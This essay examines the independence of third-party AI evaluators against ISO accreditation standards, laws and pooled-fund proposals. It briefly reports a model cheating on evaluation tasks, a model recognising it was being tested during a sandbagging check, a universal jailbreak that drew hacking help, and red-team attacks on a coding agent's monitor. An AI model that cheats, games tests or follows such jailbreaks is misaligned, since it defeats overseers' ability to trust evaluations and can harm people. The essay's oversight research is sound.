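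Goodfire would have trouble qualifying as a type A inspection body, whoever owned it. Its main product is a "model design environment" that lets customers reshape a model's behaviour. OpenAI says, in a description Mowshowitz quotes, that Goodfire's work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Helping to debug a training run is part of designing the model, which a type A body may not do. Goodfire could be type non-A, but only if the people who helped change a model did not also inspect it.

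### Anthropic's stake in Goodfire

Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, in a $50 million round led by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls interpretability one of the best bets for making AI systems understandable. Goodfire did not disclose the size of Anthropic's share. It did not name Anthropic among the investors in its next round, in February 2026, but Anthropic could have kept its existing shares without buying more.

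One of OpenAI's main competitors therefore owns part of a company that examines OpenAI's models. If the inspected item is an OpenAI model, Claude is a "similar competitive item" and Anthropic is a company that designs one. As with the lift maker that owns 20% of an inspection firm, the rule on common ownership does not quite fit this case, and whether the company counts as independent depends on whether Anthropic can influence the outcome in any way.

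An assessor would need to check the shareholder agreement for a board seat or special voting rights. The assessor should also find out whether Anthropic receives internal reports as an investor, since Goodfire's staff will see confidential details of how OpenAI trains its models. Venture capital firms often invest in several AI companies, so the assessor would also need to check the holdings of Goodfire's other investors. If Menlo Ventures also owned part of a developer, that would be common ownership in the strict sense.

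Anthropic's stake could bias Goodfire for or against OpenAI. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might like to see Goodfire find serious faults in OpenAI's models, but as a shareholder it gains if OpenAI is pleased with Goodfire's work and buys more of it.

OpenAI may have more influence over Goodfire than Anthropic does. In 2026, OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests that its founders are not simply looking for the highest price. But investors had valued the company at $1.25 billion in February, so a $5 billion bid would have been four times that. Goodfire's shareholders, including Anthropic, therefore have a reason to hope that OpenAI stays interested.

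Annex A covers the hope of a future OpenAI bid less well than Anthropic's stake, because that hope gives OpenAI no shares, votes or contractual authority. An assessor who checked only the share register would miss OpenAI's influence. Clause 4.1 would still require Goodfire to analyse the pressure, along with its staff's ties to OpenAI. During the talks, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

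### Evaluators that sell safety tools or advice

Certification would cause more trouble for Apollo Research than inspection would. In September 2026, Apollo attacked Codex auto-review, a system that checks the actions of OpenAI's coding agent, to find its weaknesses. Apollo's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* says that Apollo is now working with OpenAI to mitigate the vulnerabilities it found.

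If Apollo wanted to certify auto-review under ISO/IEC 17065, the consultancy ban in clause 4.2.6 would stop its staff from helping to design the fixes. OpenAI would have to fix the system itself or hire someone else to help, which could take longer. If a system already in use had a serious flaw, the delay could leave users exposed for a few more weeks.

Clause 4.2.6 would also limit sales of Watcher. If OpenAI used Watcher, Apollo could not certify it, because a body may not certify a product it makes. But if OpenAI used only its own monitor, the clause would let Apollo certify that monitor while selling Watcher to other companies. Apollo would then have a commercial reason to fail a rival product. The inspection standard handles this case better because its type A rules cover competing items, so it is doubtful that Apollo could qualify as type A for its work on monitoring, even if OpenAI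 never buys Watcher.

Apollo describes its product team as a separate arm of the organisation. A separate arm would not satisfy either standard, because both bans cover the whole legal entity. Apollo could move Watcher to a company outside its control, but the two companies would also need different managers. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists the chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, under both "Leadership" and "Monitoring & Product".

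Apollo's website also carries praise from OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. ISO lists marketing as a source of risk to impartiality, and these endorsements probably help Apollo attract customers. Apollo might find it awkward to keep them on its homepage if it published a report that OpenAI's safeguards do not work.

The product business also has advantages for an evaluator. People who build monitors know how monitors fail, and income from Watcher's customers could make Apollo less dependent on developers. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, limits that dependence by capping revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10% of its total, under the policy in *We are committed to transparency*. The kettle laboratory, by comparison, gets 55% of its revenue from a single client.

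### Redaction, attestation and delay

OpenAI's publication terms used to be much stricter. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its contracts for pre-release testing. The contracts treated their own terms and the evaluator's results as OpenAI's confidential information, and required OpenAI's written approval before publication. OpenAI offered to pay all its evaluators, though some declined, and promised that no payment would depend on the results. An evaluator under those publication terms would have struggled to qualify as type A, as METR would have under Anthropic's old veto.

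The 2026 terms are better, giving the evaluators more control over what they publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The ban on removing information because it is unfavourable will be hard to enforce. Almost everything about an unreleased model is confidential, so OpenAI could nearly always give a legitimate reason for removing an embarrassing detail.

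Apollo also may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In the kettle factory, an inspector who heard from a worker that the night shift skips the leakage test could report it only if the manufacturer confirmed it or the inspector found that the test records were missing. The rule keeps rumours out of reports, but employees are most useful when they know something that nobody has written down, and the rule gives OpenAI a say over that evidence. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. A count of requests and refusals would help, because two refusals out of 50 requests would look very different from 30.

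Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its terms bar it from publishing results about such models. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes over redactions. Some people with authority over the company will therefore read any criticism, but they sit on the board of the organisation under review. Other developers also want such control. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

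Accreditation would not remove any of these limits, because the standards make client information confidential by default. That default works for products such as kettles because a buyer or regulator can insist on a certificate, which a manufacturer cannot show if its product failed, even if it hides the test result. If a developer can release a model without any certificate, the lack of one would not alert anyone to a bad report that stays secret. An accredited AI evaluator would therefore need a right to publish from its contract, a scheme or the law.

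Delaying publication raises a similar problem. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the seven principles OpenAI published for outside evaluators in September 2026 include time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay is reasonable when a report describes a way around a safeguard that criminals could copy. It is harder to justify when the finding is that the company's tests are poorly designed, since nobody can exploit that in the same way. FAR.AI may withhold a result to prevent a clear danger to safety, such as an unpatched vulnerability, but not to spare a company competitive harm.

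Even a modest delay could make a report less useful. Transluce's six weeks begin in early December, so it should finish in mid-January. If OpenAI then asked for a 90-day delay, readers would wait until mid-April. By then the second assessment could be under way, and outsiders could not have used the first report to argue for better terms.

#### OpenAI's own advice on trustworthy evaluations

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, asks evaluators to report what claim they tested, on which system, with what budget and methods, and how they checked that the result was valid. It illustrates why these details matter with METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which estimated the longest task the model could complete, measured by how long a human would take. The estimate fell from about 13 hours to about six after human reviewers found that the model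 had cheated on some of the tasks counted as successes.

Another example is Apollo's test of whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model answered correctly. But in 52% of samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it knew it was being tested, compared with none in a control condition, so a reader who saw only the scores would have trusted the result too much.

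In both examples, the most informative evidence came from detailed records of what the model did or wrote, which are also the records OpenAI could most easily call confidential. The playbook makes its list of details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns" and does not specify who should decide when an evaluator and a developer disagree. It also has no rules on who may own or fund an evaluator, so an evaluator owned entirely by OpenAI could follow all of its advice. In ISO's terms, the playbook covers competence and reporting, but not impartiality.

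### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has no investors and no products to sell. It is part of a government department and is publicly funded, so a developer cannot threaten its income. It still relies on developers for access to unreleased models and for information about how their safeguards work.

According to OpenAI, the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method of attack that got the model to give forbidden help with hacking on all the malicious requests they tried. OpenAI publicised this result, though it was embarrassing for the company. But OpenAI had supplied the requests. This made little difference once the attack worked on all of them, but if the safeguards had held, readers would have had to ask whether OpenAI had chosen requests that its model was good at refusing.

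The institute's type depends on how much of the government an assessor counts as its legal entity. No part of a type A body's legal entity may purchase or use the inspected items, and civil servants use AI models. An assessor could excuse ordinary office use, as with a lift inspection firm that uses the lift in its own building. It would be harder to excuse a ministry that planned to buy a model for a large public service and asked the institute to inspect it first, because the government would then be the purchaser and the institute would be carrying out a second-party inspection. ISO allows different types for different activities, so the institute might be type A for models the government does not plan to buy and non-A for those it does.

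NATA reads the 2026 edition as requiring a type A body to be independent of purchasers and regulators as well as makers. If Parliament gave the institute's department the power to license frontier models and to order developers to provide access, the institute would sit inside a regulator and could lose type A status on this reading. Yet the same powers would remove developers' main hold over the institute, which is that they might withhold the next model after a critical report.

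There is some sense in this. A department that has licensed a model may not want its own inspectors to find that it made a mistake, and a government that hopes to attract investment from developers has more reason to avoid bad news. Parliament could keep both advantages by giving a separate regulator the licensing power and the institute its own legal right of access. Without that separation, the institute would be type non-A, the same category as Goodfire, although OpenAI could try to buy Goodfire and could not buy the institute.

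## Rules written for AI evaluators, compared with the ISO standards

Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated separate terms with the evaluators they gave access to. Some legislators, AI evaluators and professional auditors now want general rules instead, as do some researchers who would change how developers pay for evaluation. Their proposals are often stricter about money than the ISO standards, but many depend on enforcement bodies that do not exist yet.

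### European law

Article 31 of the EU AI Act of 2024 contains a rule much like ISO's rule for type A bodies. It applies to notified bodies, which assess certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. A notified body must be independent of the system's provider, other companies with an economic interest in the system, and the provider's competitors. Its top managers and assessment staff may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy that could conflict with their independence of judgement.

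Article 31 expressly lets a notified body use the systems it assesses if its own operations need them. The ISO standards largely leave this to the assessor's judgment, so a similar exception would help evaluators such as METR, which uses developers' models in its own research. Article 31 is vaguer than the ISO standards about shareholdings. Under the standards, an assessor would ask whether Anthropic, as a shareholder in Goodfire, can influence Goodfire's findings about OpenAI. Article 31 requires independence from the assessed company's competitors but does not include this test, so a national authority would have to decide whether a small stake is too much.

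Article 31 of the EU AI Act does not change who pays for an assessment, and the provider normally chooses its notified body. Its advantage over voluntary accreditation is legal force. National authorities designate notified bodies, and a body whose designation they suspend or withdraw can no longer carry out the assessments the Act requires.

Notified bodies do not assess frontier models as such, because the Act regulates general-purpose models separately. Developers of those models can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under its Appendix 3.5, signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). The developer must therefore find an evaluator and decide for itself whether that evaluator is independent. A developer that owns no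 shares in an evaluator might honestly consider it independent, and overlook the fact that it supplies most of the evaluator's income. Under the ISO system, an accreditation body would examine the same relationship, and the developer would not be its customer.

### American law

US legislators have taken up the idea of an independent verification organisation (IVO), a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys the laws and bills as of October 2026. Two of its authors work at Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that could gain from wider mandates.

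| Law or bill | Who approves evaluators | Provision that bears on independence | Must developers undergo assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Applicants must demonstrate independence, expertise and documented methods | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection, for a pilot with up to five IVOs | Verified companies can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases | No |
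| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Not specified | Auditors must be "financially independent" from frontier companies | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Ohio HB 628, introduced December 2025 | Attorney General | Independence from the AI industry; the state can revoke a licence if that independence is compromised | No |
| Great American AI Act, federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Evaluators are immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct | The draft outlines audits twice a year |

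A separate federal bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months by IVOs licensed by the Department of Commerce. A companion California law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

Illinois is the only state in the table that has enacted a duty on developers. According to Charnock and colleagues, a large frontier developer must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". Since the developer hires the auditor and presumably pays it, "financially independent" can hardly mean that the auditor takes no money from the developer. It might mean that the auditor owns no shares in the developer, or that it could survive losing the developer's fees. The kettle laboratory, which gets 55% of its revenue from one client, would pass the test of share ownership but probably fail the test of surviving without the client's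 fees. ISO's rules on inspection bodies are more precise about shares and directors, but they contain nothing as direct as a requirement that the body could survive losing a client's fees.

The Illinois audit is also limited to compliance with the section of the law that requires developers to publish a safety framework, and each developer writes its own framework. An auditor could be completely independent and still have to apply a standard that the developer chose.

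Connecticut's law could increase the pressure on evaluators. If a favourable assessment helps a company defend itself in court, the company has more to lose from an unfavourable one, and more reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Companies need some reason to volunteer, but this incentive makes the state's choice of evaluators more important. The pilot will have at most five evaluators, so the state can watch each of them closely.

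The immunity in the federal draft addresses what ISO's drafting aid calls intimidation, because a developer could not threaten a small evaluator with a ruinous lawsuit over a critical report. The immunity would apparently also prevent someone harmed by a model from suing the evaluator that had carelessly approved it. ISO/IEC 17065 instead requires certification bodies to have insurance or reserves to cover their liabilities, which leaves them with a financial reason to be careful.

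Virginia has so far only commissioned a study. A law enacted in April 2026 directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and to report by 1 November (Brown, 2026, *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*). The questions Brown lists cover risk metrics, existing standards for mitigating risk, ways to test whether mitigations work, and practice in other states. None is specifically about who should own or pay an evaluator.

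Kalkar and colleagues quote a report that researchers at Virginia State University prepared for the commission. Survey respondents rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification, and rated a hybrid of IVOs and other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms. The report also warns that if developers decide which evidence evaluators see, the evaluators are merely "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". Rules on ownership would not prevent developers from controlling the evidence in this way.

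Anthropic has proposed a draft bill under which, according to Kalkar and colleagues, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. That finding could stop a release, but most of an evaluator's other criticisms would have no legal effect. A developer would therefore have a strong reason to concentrate its pressure on whether the evaluator makes that finding.

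### *Frontier AI Auditing* and AEF-1

The most detailed independence rules for AI evaluators come from researchers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors use deep access to non-public information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. Its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluators to which the rules might one day apply.

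| Subject | *Frontier AI Auditing* | ISO standards |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on one client | Auditors should avoid "material" dependence | A risk to analyse, with no figure |
| Payment tied to results | Ruled out | The 2026 inspection standard forbids paying inspectors in a way that influences results |
| Shares in the developer | None for lead auditors; others disclose theirs | Type A rules cover links between companies; a tester's own shares are a risk to analyse |
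| Staff movement | Cooling-off periods in both directions | A waiting period for former consultants who would review or certify a product |
| Consultancy | Strict separation from audit work | Banned for certification bodies, and for type A inspection bodies on the items they inspect |
| Disclosure | Public registers of conflicts and financial ties | Mostly to accreditation bodies and impartiality committees |
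| Enforcement | A new oversight body that can revoke accreditation | National accreditation bodies |

The rule on revenue fills the most obvious gap in clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 17025. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields usually define material dependence as 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. To bring the kettle manufacturer's share of its fees below 15% without losing any of that work, the laboratory would have to grow its other business almost sevenfold.

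AI evaluators would struggle even more, because there are so few frontier developers. An evaluator that earned all its income equally from these developers would need seven of them as clients to keep each under 15%, and ten to bring each down to 10%. With five, each would supply 20%. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, and suggest that evaluators could also work for other AI companies or sell services besides audits. Selling other services creates new conflicts, as Apollo's monitoring product shows.

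The rule on shares also makes allowance for the small size of the field. Many experts hold shares in developers, often private companies, that they cannot sell quickly, and excluding them all might leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues therefore ban direct shareholdings only for the lead auditor. A team member could hold shares worth several years' salary and still test the developer's safeguards, provided the report disclosed this and someone else led the work. This is a weakness because the specialist who runs the test often has more influence over its result than the person who signs the report.

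Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between evaluators and developers in either direction. Unlike ISO's waiting periods, these would also cover an evaluator who leaves for a job at the developer. Charnock and colleagues also suggest cooling-off periods, but to protect a developer's trade secrets. A developer and an evaluator might therefore agree to such a clause for different reasons, and a period long enough for one purpose could be too short for the other.

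Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which have no counterpart in the ISO standards. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and can rule out materially significant deception by the company at the highest. The proposal places the best current practice at level 1, recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and considers levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. ISO's categories for inspection bodies describe how separate the inspector is from the parties. A reader would benefit from both labels, because an evaluator without conflicts of interest can still be fooled if it sees only selected documents, and complete access does not prevent bias.

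The lead author's institute, AVERI, shows how hard it is to find money without ties to the industry. The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million and that its donors include employees of leading AI companies. METR refuses such donations. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, sees the donations as a sign that insiders want more accountability. He may well be right, but under ISO's standards the donations would still be a relationship to analyse.

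#### What AEF-1 adds

AEF-1 is a standard for single evaluations rather than for organisations. The AI Evaluator Forum published it as a set of minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations and updated the first version in December 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) groups these conditions under access, resources, analytic autonomy and transparency about methods. An evaluator needs at least open-ended access to query the model, and ideally access to its internals. It also needs enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, the methods and how it presents the results.

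AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest are stricter than those in *Frontier AI Auditing* in one respect. According to Kalkar and colleagues, anyone who holds shares directly in the evaluated company, or whose immediate family does, should step aside from evaluating it, whether or not they lead the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues add that AEF-1 forbids payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. AEF-1 does not seem to forbid financial dependence itself.

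Because AEF-1 applies to each evaluation, it can catch problems that accreditation might miss. An accredited evaluator could work freely for one developer in March, then accept a two-week limit and a narrow list of permitted questions from another in April. Its accreditation certificate would be the same for both jobs, but only the first would meet AEF-1. But AEF-1 has much weaker enforcement than accreditation. Brundage and colleagues describe the Forum as recommending baseline terms for contracts between developers and evaluators. A developer can decline the terms, and no assessor visits to check whether an evaluator that claims to follow them does.

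Adan and colleagues also point out that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has enough access to be worth assessing. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes, and distinguished control over an evaluation's design from control over the computing, data, funding and models it uses. Evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources had at most partial independence. In one 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that Kenya ran the models.

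ISO's rules concentrate on owners, managers and contracts, so this kind of dependence is easy to miss. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but free credits from a provider as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them. METR's free tokens from developers would also count as only partly under its control. An ISO assessor could reach the same conclusion under "shared resources", but only if they thought to ask who can switch off the tools.

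Some guidance relies on disclosure alone. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), tells evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer so that readers can judge possible bias and decide whether they need further independent tests. The ISO standards require more internal work on impartiality but less public disclosure. For example, a laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 must analyse its dependence on a client but does not have to mention it in the test report. An AI evaluator could easily analyse its dependence on the developer and also disclose it.

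### The audit profession's answer

Shea Brown, founder of the AI assurance firm BABL AI, thinks the field is wasting effort on these questions. In his view, accountants settled long ago how to structure independence and what makes a report credible. He recommends ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. Under this standard, an independent professional examines evidence about a claim and gives an opinion that others can rely on.

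ISAE 3000 separates five roles. One party is responsible for the subject matter, another may measure it, a third commissions the work, the practitioner gives an opinion, and the intended users rely on that opinion. For example, OpenAI could be responsible for a model, METR could test it, a regulator could commission an audit firm to examine METR's evidence, and the public could rely on the firm's opinion. The practitioner must be independent of the responsible party. This requirement is stricter than that of ISO/IEC 17025, under which a manufacturer's own laboratory can gain accreditation.

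ISAE 3000 also requires suitable criteria, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable ones. This would be useful for risk reports, because a practitioner would have to ask whether criteria written by the developer are neutral before using them, whereas an inspector could apply Anthropic's own capability thresholds and find that a model complied.

The distinction between two levels of assurance is also useful. With reasonable assurance, the practitioner gives a positive opinion, while with limited assurance, the practitioner reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material error. Limited assurance would suit a short review, because readers could see from the wording that the reviewer had not examined everything.

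Brown's best evidence is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including their recommendation algorithms. The European Commission based the audit method on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. Brown, whose firm lobbied for this, reports that the structure worked. Audit firms could check whether a platform had a risk process and followed its policies. They were much less ready to assess how the algorithms behaved, because few criteria existed and each firm had to develop its own.

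Brown concludes that the field should work on criteria rather than independence. He is probably right about where technical work is most needed, and he admits that auditors still lack guidance on systems whose answers vary from run to run. But auditing is a weak example of a profession that has solved the payment problem, because audit firms also take their fees from the companies they audit. ISAE 3000 allows the responsible party to commission the work.

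Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Arthur Andersen ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. They add that research on financial auditing has found that such incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour. Kalkar and colleagues give a similar example from before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another.

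After Enron, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 rather than rely on the profession's ethics. The Act barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a public body that inspects auditors' work and can punish them. Listed companies still pay their auditors. Following ISAE 3000 would not by itself bring an opinion on an AI model under this oversight, because the PCAOB oversees the auditors of public companies, not everyone who gives assurance.

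ISO's rules and the accountants' rules have more in common than Brown's argument suggests. The accountants' international code of ethics lists self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation as threats to judgement, which are five of the six in ISO's 2005 drafting aid. Both systems allow the client to pay and make the professional responsible for managing the resulting threats. Auditors face firmer limits on fees from one client, while under the ISO system accreditation bodies examine the organisation against a published standard. An AI evaluator that adopted either system would still have to persuade readers that a developer's money had not affected its opinion.

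### A pooled fund

In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators, instead of paying evaluators directly. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies with capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion a year, that would be about $10 million to $50 million a year each, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to the audit fees of large US companies.

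An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. It would set criteria for evaluators, such as a record of adversarial testing and good security. Evaluators assigned to a single developer would rotate after a set period, and a protected channel would let them report interference. Koivula and Tlaie also want formal accreditation later, once standards for AI assessments exist, so they see the fund as complementing accreditation.

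None of the three ISO standards offers this protection. If a fund gave the kettle laboratory its jobs and paid its fees, the laboratory could fail a kettle without losing the manufacturer's next order.

A developer angry about a report could no longer punish the evaluator directly, but because the plan is voluntary, it could threaten to withdraw from the fund that chose the evaluator. If five developers each paid $30 million, one withdrawal would cost the fund 20% of its income, more than the 10% or 15% that other fields allow an auditor to receive from one client. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, supply the first money, so this pressure could be present from the start.

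Kalkar and colleagues would make the payments compulsory by law. A fund administrator would collect fees and assign the work, and neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the fund. A developer could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay evaluators for completing stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A separate reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto.

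They draw on several precedents, each of which solves part of the problem.

| Precedent | How the money flows | Limit as a model |
|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | Public companies and broker-dealers pay a compulsory fee | It supports the overseer, while companies still pay their own auditors |
| US drug reviews | Drug companies pay fees to the regulator that reviews their trials | A public agency makes the decision, so the model needs a capable regulator |
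| Skilled-person reviews by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority | The firm pays, but the regulator can require the review and appoint the reviewer | It applies to individual cases |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta pays into an irrevocable trust, at first $130 million over six years | The board relies on Meta to top up the trust |

The drug fees are perhaps the closest match, because companies cannot avoid them by choosing a friendlier regulator. The PCAOB is less similar than it looks, because a fund that paid for every evaluation would go further than American financial auditing has gone since Enron, more than 20 years ago.

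Evaluators might depend on a pooled fund for nearly all their income, and an administrator who preferred uncritical reports could assign fewer jobs to more critical evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a committee with fixed terms, published rules for assigning work, and an annual audit of the fund. Much would depend on who sits on that committee and how many members share an interest, as with a certification body's impartiality committee.

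A fund would also not solve the dependence on access, so it would change little about METR's position at Anthropic. Kalkar and colleagues address access separately by proposing an arbitration authority with the final say on disputed requests. They would also let an evaluator report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a developer could not pass by withholding documents. An evaluator could adopt this second rule immediately, without a new institution.

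### Accreditation so far, and the case for extending it

Accreditation bodies seem to have approached AI mostly through management systems. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against it. The Indian accreditation body NABCB had a document-review form for these certification bodies by 2026. Brown warns that this kind of certification assesses something different from a model test. A company can have excellent procedures and still use a hiring model that produces biased results.

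ISO/IEC 17025 is general enough for a laboratory to seek accreditation for a particular AI test, if it can show that the test is valid. But Kalkar and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators yet exist. In September 2025 the British government published a plan for third-party AI assurance, which includes an £11 million innovation fund and a group of stakeholders to do the early work on a code of ethics and a skills framework.

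Supporters of ISO accreditation can reasonably answer that many of the missing institutions and procedures already exist for other products. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a cybersecurity and compliance firm, makes this argument in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a set of interviews by Fathom, an organisation that supports IVO laws. He concedes that there will always be a "perception of loss of impartiality when it's a pay-for-play business", and his remedy is an accreditor that holds all evaluators to the same rules. Most of the other proposals would need a new accreditor, while UKAS, DAkkS and NATA already have assessors, appeals procedures and the power to suspend accreditation.

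International recognition is an even stronger argument. An evaluator that works in California, Illinois, Ohio and the EU could have to meet four definitions of independence, each with its own authority checking compliance. Under the mutual recognition arrangement, one accreditation can support reports in many countries if regulators choose to accept it. Developers release their models worldwide, so separate licences would mostly add cost, which small evaluators would find hardest to bear.

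The ISO wording has also been in use for decades. If a rule requires evaluators to be "financially independent", someone has to decide whether a loan, a spouse's job or a shareholder with a 20% stake breaks it. ISO's clauses, ILAC's guidance and ACCREDIA's 40 situations already cover many such cases. Certification bodies have disputed small details with accreditation bodies, such as whether one person can serve as an impartiality committee, and have received published answers. A new law would start that process again, probably with less experienced people on both sides.

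The ISO standards also allow accreditation schemes to add further rules. A scheme for AI evaluators could require type A status and add four rules: a revenue limit from *Frontier AI Auditing*, the AEF-1 rule on shares, a cooling-off period in both directions, and a right to publish. A regulator could then refer to the scheme in a single sentence. Adding these rules to an existing system should be quicker than building a new one.

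The argument about existing assessors is the weakest part of the case. These assessors know how to examine ownership charts and contracts, but judging whether an AI evaluator has explained away a bad result requires people who understand the tests. Such people are scarce, and many work for developers or evaluators. Audits under the Digital Services Act had the same problem, because experienced firms could check procedures but not algorithms. If an accreditation body hired a former Anthropic researcher to assess METR, it would gain expertise but create another conflict of interest.

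Kalkar and colleagues borrow a technique from forensic science that might reduce this problem. Proficiency tests, for which ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements, check whether a practitioner reaches the right answer on a case whose answer the organiser already knows. If the organiser slips such cases into routine work, the practitioner cannot prepare for them. An organiser could give an AI evaluator several models with the same hidden flaw, attributing some to the evaluator's main client and the rest to other companies. If the evaluator found the flaw in nine of the ten models attributed to other companies, but only five of the ten attributed to its main client, it would need to explain the difference. With only ten models in each group, chance could produce such a gap about one time in seven, so the organiser would need to repeat the exercise.

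Results like these could also help an accreditation assessor prove, when asked to, that a relationship affects impartiality. Developers would have to lend models to produce them, and an evaluator with employee-like access would be hard to deceive about whose model it was examining. The technique already looks practical for remote tests through an ordinary interface.
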